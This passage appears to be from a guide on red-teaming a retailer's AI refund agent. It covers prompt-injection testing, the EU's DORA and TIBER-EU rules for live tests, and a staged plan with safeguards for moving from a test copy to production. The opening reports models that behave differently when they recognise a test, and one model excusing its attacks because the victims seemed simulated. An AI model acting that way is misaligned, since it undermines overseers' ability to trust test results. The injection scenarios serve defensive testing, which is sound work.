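A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. A model may also behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. As an example of the latter, Järviniemi and colleagues found Mythos 5 excusing its attacks on the ground that the victims were simulated.

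Suppose an injection works in 6 per cent of runs when the refund agent believes the customer is real, and in 1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of runs on the copy, the testers will measure a success rate of 2 per cent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6), a third of the live rate. If Knecht's finding holds for this agent, the success rate is nearly the same whether or not it suspects a test, so the result on the copy will be close to the live rate. Moving the test to the live shop may also help less than expected, because a crude attack looks like a test there too.

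### Live tests that the law requires

Some financial firms must test their live systems, not just copies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires these firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the methods of attackers who pose a real threat to the firm. Under Article 26 (as published by Springlex, 2022), the tests take place on live production systems at least every three years, although a regulator can change the interval.

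The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which financial firms must run live tests. It covers systemically important banks, the largest insurers and trading venues, the institutions that hold securities and settle trades, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test, or add one whose risks do. According to *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, the law's ordinary testing rules apply to financial firms in general, so the live test is in addition to other testing.

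The Commission justifies live tests by arguing that a conventional penetration test often examines one system in isolation and doesn't show how a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, would cope with a targeted attack. The Commission based its method on the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a voluntary guide that explains how to run such tests.

The firm's management body approves the scope of the test, and then it goes to the responsible authority for approval, which is the ECB for the largest euro-area banks. The authority can also block the choice of testers, and it must approve a report on likely attackers before the testers write their plan. Both the authority and the control team, a small group of the firm's staff who manage the test, must approve the plan. The control team's leader and the authority's test managers must agree to any later change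 to the timetable, scope or targets. The firm has six months from notification to submit its scope, and the attacks last at least 12 weeks.

The only people who know about the test are the control team, the management body, the authority, the testers and the outside firm that researches likely attackers, and they refer to it by a code name. The bank's defenders aren't told, because they would be more alert than usual if they expected an attack. If they find out, the bank may not receive the attestation that its test met the requirements, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). Some members of the control team are senior in the chain through which staff report incidents, so they hear when the defenders detect something and can prevent an unnecessary call to the police, a precaution that would have helped in Iowa.

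The control team's leader may suspend the test in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to data or critical services. The ECB's framework is broader and lets the control team halt a test at any time because of possible damage. Under the ECB's guide for the largest banks, the team needs the agreement of the authority's test manager to order a pause, which could cause a delay in an emergency. But the regulation takes precedence, according to the guide, so a leader who sees real damage can presumably stop the test first and call the test manager afterwards.

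The Commission lists the dangers of testing live systems, which include system crashes and the loss or disclosure of data. It tries to limit them partly by setting requirements for testers. An outside team needs insurance, five references, a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. Testers may not make uncontrolled changes to data, deliberately interrupt critical services or leave the agreed scope. Afterwards, they must remove any malware they installed and tell the firm which accounts they compromised. The ECB's framework also asks firms to check before the test that they can restore the affected systems from backups.

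### Whether these rules cover AI agents

Neither the regulation nor the ECB's framework sets rules for testing AI agents. An agent could still be included in a test, since both cover the people, processes and technology behind a firm's critical functions. An agent that approves payments would be an attractive target. The testers normally follow at least three scenarios based on known threats, but one may instead be based on a threat that experts expect to emerge. The ECB calls this "scenario-X", and a new kind of attack on a bank's agent would fit it well.

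More recent documents from supervisors do not fill the gap. In a July 2026 letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board asked the chief executives of the largest banks for plans to speed up software repairs and improve monitoring, but not for threat-led tests of the banks' own agents (Buch, 2026). The European Systemic Risk Board (2026) says in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* that resilience will depend partly on firms knowing where they use AI, including in internal agents. A bank that doesn't know this can't reliably decide which agents to include in a test.

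The banking precedent also applies imperfectly to agents. A human tester who breaks into a payment system can stop before making a payment, and the ban on uncontrolled changes relies on testers doing so. A tester who plants an injection doesn't control whether the agent then makes a payment, so the bank would have to limit the agent's tools from outside to meet the ban.

### The case for improving the copy first

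Engineers can remove many of the differences between the live agent and its copy that seem to justify live tests. A nightly script can compare the permissions of the two. Network records show which services the live agent contacts, including forgotten ones. Engineers can mask the strangest live orders and add them to the test data. Once OpenAI's simulated tools had enough real context, they were almost indistinguishable from real ones.

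Even defenders' reactions can be tested in part. The retailer could send alerts from the copy to the queue that its security staff watch, and tell only their manager about the test. This would show how the staff respond to an alert, but not whether the live systems would have raised one.

The retailer can recover from a lost refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. A live test therefore makes sense only for a question that the copy can't answer, and only with the least access needed to answer it. Testers can usually use the copy to find out whether the model obeys a certain injection. They may need a live check to confirm that the live payment key refuses refunds above $200, but they can do this without the agent, by requesting a $201 refund on their own $250 order.

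### A sequence from copy to live system

For questions that involve the live agent, the retailer can move towards production in five steps. In each step, the testers attack a separate instance of the agent that has its own memory and serves no real customers.

Published practice is clearest about when an agent can leave the test environment. Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* requires a development team to submit the results of test attacks to security reviewers before an agent goes live. If the attacks reveal weaknesses above a set severity, the team must fix them and repeat the test. An agent that answers common questions needs only a basic scan, while one that can move money needs a more thorough test. Microsoft, which sells the scanning tool, presents this as a condition for release rather than for live testing. The condition suits live testing too,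 because an agent that is unsafe to release is also a poor candidate for attacks in production.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, adds that besides good behaviour in tests, the organisation needs an owner for the agent, monitoring, an incident plan and a way to roll back changes. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company behind the scoring system he proposes, combines four scores out of 100 with a geometric mean, which a weak score lowers more than it would an ordinary average. An agent that scores 95 on three measures and 20 on governance has an ordinary average of 76 and a geometric mean of 64. Because even 64 could pass, certain faults block release whatever the total. The retailer can apply this idea without the scores. If nobody can shut the agent down, no live step should begin, however well the agent resisted attacks on the copy.

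*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety, lists controls for agents already in use, such as permission gates, human approval and takeover, rollback and audit logs. The last step below uses all of these. The order of the steps and most of their conditions are based on reasoning.

| Step | Entry conditions | Approver | Stop condition | Remaining risk | Basis |
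|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test copy | Every tool points to a test endpoint | Head of security | A call reaches a live system | The copy differs from the live agent | Published practice |
| 2. Shadow mode: real inputs, blocked actions | No serious findings open; no live keys in the environment | Head of security and privacy officer | An action gets through, or customer data leaves the agreed store | Real data in transcripts | Partly published: OpenAI has replayed real conversations |
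| 3. Read-only tools | Direct attempts to write with the key fail | The same, plus the order database's owner | A real customer's details appear in a reply | The agent can read real records | Reasoning |
| 4. Test accounts in production | Restoring from backup works; providers permit the test | The same, plus the head of customer service | A record outside the test accounts changes | Unknown links to other systems | Reasoning |
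| 5. A few reversible actions | Earlier surprises explained; spending cap enforced outside the agent | The same, plus finance; one person approves each action | An action differs from what the person approved | Mistaken approvals; messages already sent | Human approval published; its use here is reasoning |

In shadow mode, the test instance receives a copy of each message that customers send to the live agent. The harness records and blocks the instance's tool calls, and nobody receives its replies. When the instance looks up an order, the harness returns the result that the live agent received for the same request, so the instance needs no access to the database. Matching the variety of real conversations with invented customers would take more work. If the shop handles 500 conversations a day, a fault that appears in 1 conversation in 1,000 has about a 97 per cent chance of showing up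 within a week (1 − 0.999^3500).

Shadow mode has two problems. If a tester hides an injection in the notes of a real order, the live agent reads it too, so testers must insert attacks after the point where the harness copies the messages. The live and shadow conversations also diverge. If the live agent asks for a photograph of the kettle while the shadow instance wants to issue a refund, the customer's next message will contain a photograph, and the shadow instance's reply to it will be poor evidence of how it would behave. Testers should rely mainly on the first decision where the two differ.

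With read-only tools, the test instance queries the live order database, so testers can find out whether the database's own access rules stop the agent from reading other customers' orders. They should aim their attacks at fictional customers planted in the database, so that a successful attack leaks an invented address. However, the agent can still reach the real records, and an attack may return one of those instead.

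Test accounts let the agent make changes in the live shop. The testers open ordinary customer accounts there and order a product code that the warehouse ignores. The agent may edit those accounts' orders, but its refund requests still go to the payment company's test service. This step is the most likely to reveal the forwarding rule that someone in the accounts department set up. Card-industry rules require businesses to remove test accounts before a system goes live, so the retailer should ask its assessor whether it may create accounts for a short test afterwards, and should close them when the test ends. The platform's terms may also rule this step out. For example, ServiceNow's programme covers test instances, and Ping Identity bars penetration tests in production.

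In the last step, the agent makes perhaps 20 real refunds of $1 each to the testers' own cards. An employee approves or rejects each refund after seeing its exact amount, order and card. The employee shouldn't see the agent's explanation, which an attacker may have written. If the payment company enforces the $1 limit, the retailer can lose at most $20. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions and the key accepts refunds of up to $200, the 20 refunds could cost $4,000. The confirmation emails must go only to the testers.

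Twenty refunds without a fault are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, because that result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. Estimates of success rates have to come from the thousands of runs on the copy and from shadow mode. The twenty refunds can show that the live connections work as they did in the copy, for example that the spending cap holds and that a rejected refund stays rejected.

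### Extra terms for a live test

The head of security can approve attacks on a copy without anyone else's agreement because few other people depend on it. A mistake in the live shop affects customers, the accounts and the staff who answer complaints, so the managers responsible for them must also agree. The payment company and the platform must permit the test on their live services, since permission to use a test service doesn't cover the live one.

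The approval should state the hours of the test, preferably quiet ones with the right staff on duty, and the largest real loss the signers accept. It should name the person who will be present throughout with the authority to stop the test. It should also say who will contact a customer affected by a mistake and what the retailer will offer them. The credentials should expire when the session ends. The signers must sign again before each new step, after seeing the results of the previous one.

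The retailer also has to decide whether to tell its security staff about the test. Secrecy makes sense for a bank that wants to measure how its own staff respond and has a control team to contain any confusion. The retailer's five steps mainly examine the agent and its connections, so it should tell its staff. If it later wants to see whether they would notice an attack, it can run a separate exercise using actions whose effects it already knows from the earlier steps.

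Many reviews can end before the fifth step. If shadow mode and read-only access reveal no problems beyond those already found in the copy, the retailer may decide that it would learn too little from 20 real refunds to justify the trouble. A new payment company or a change to the live agent's permissions would be a good reason to reconsider.
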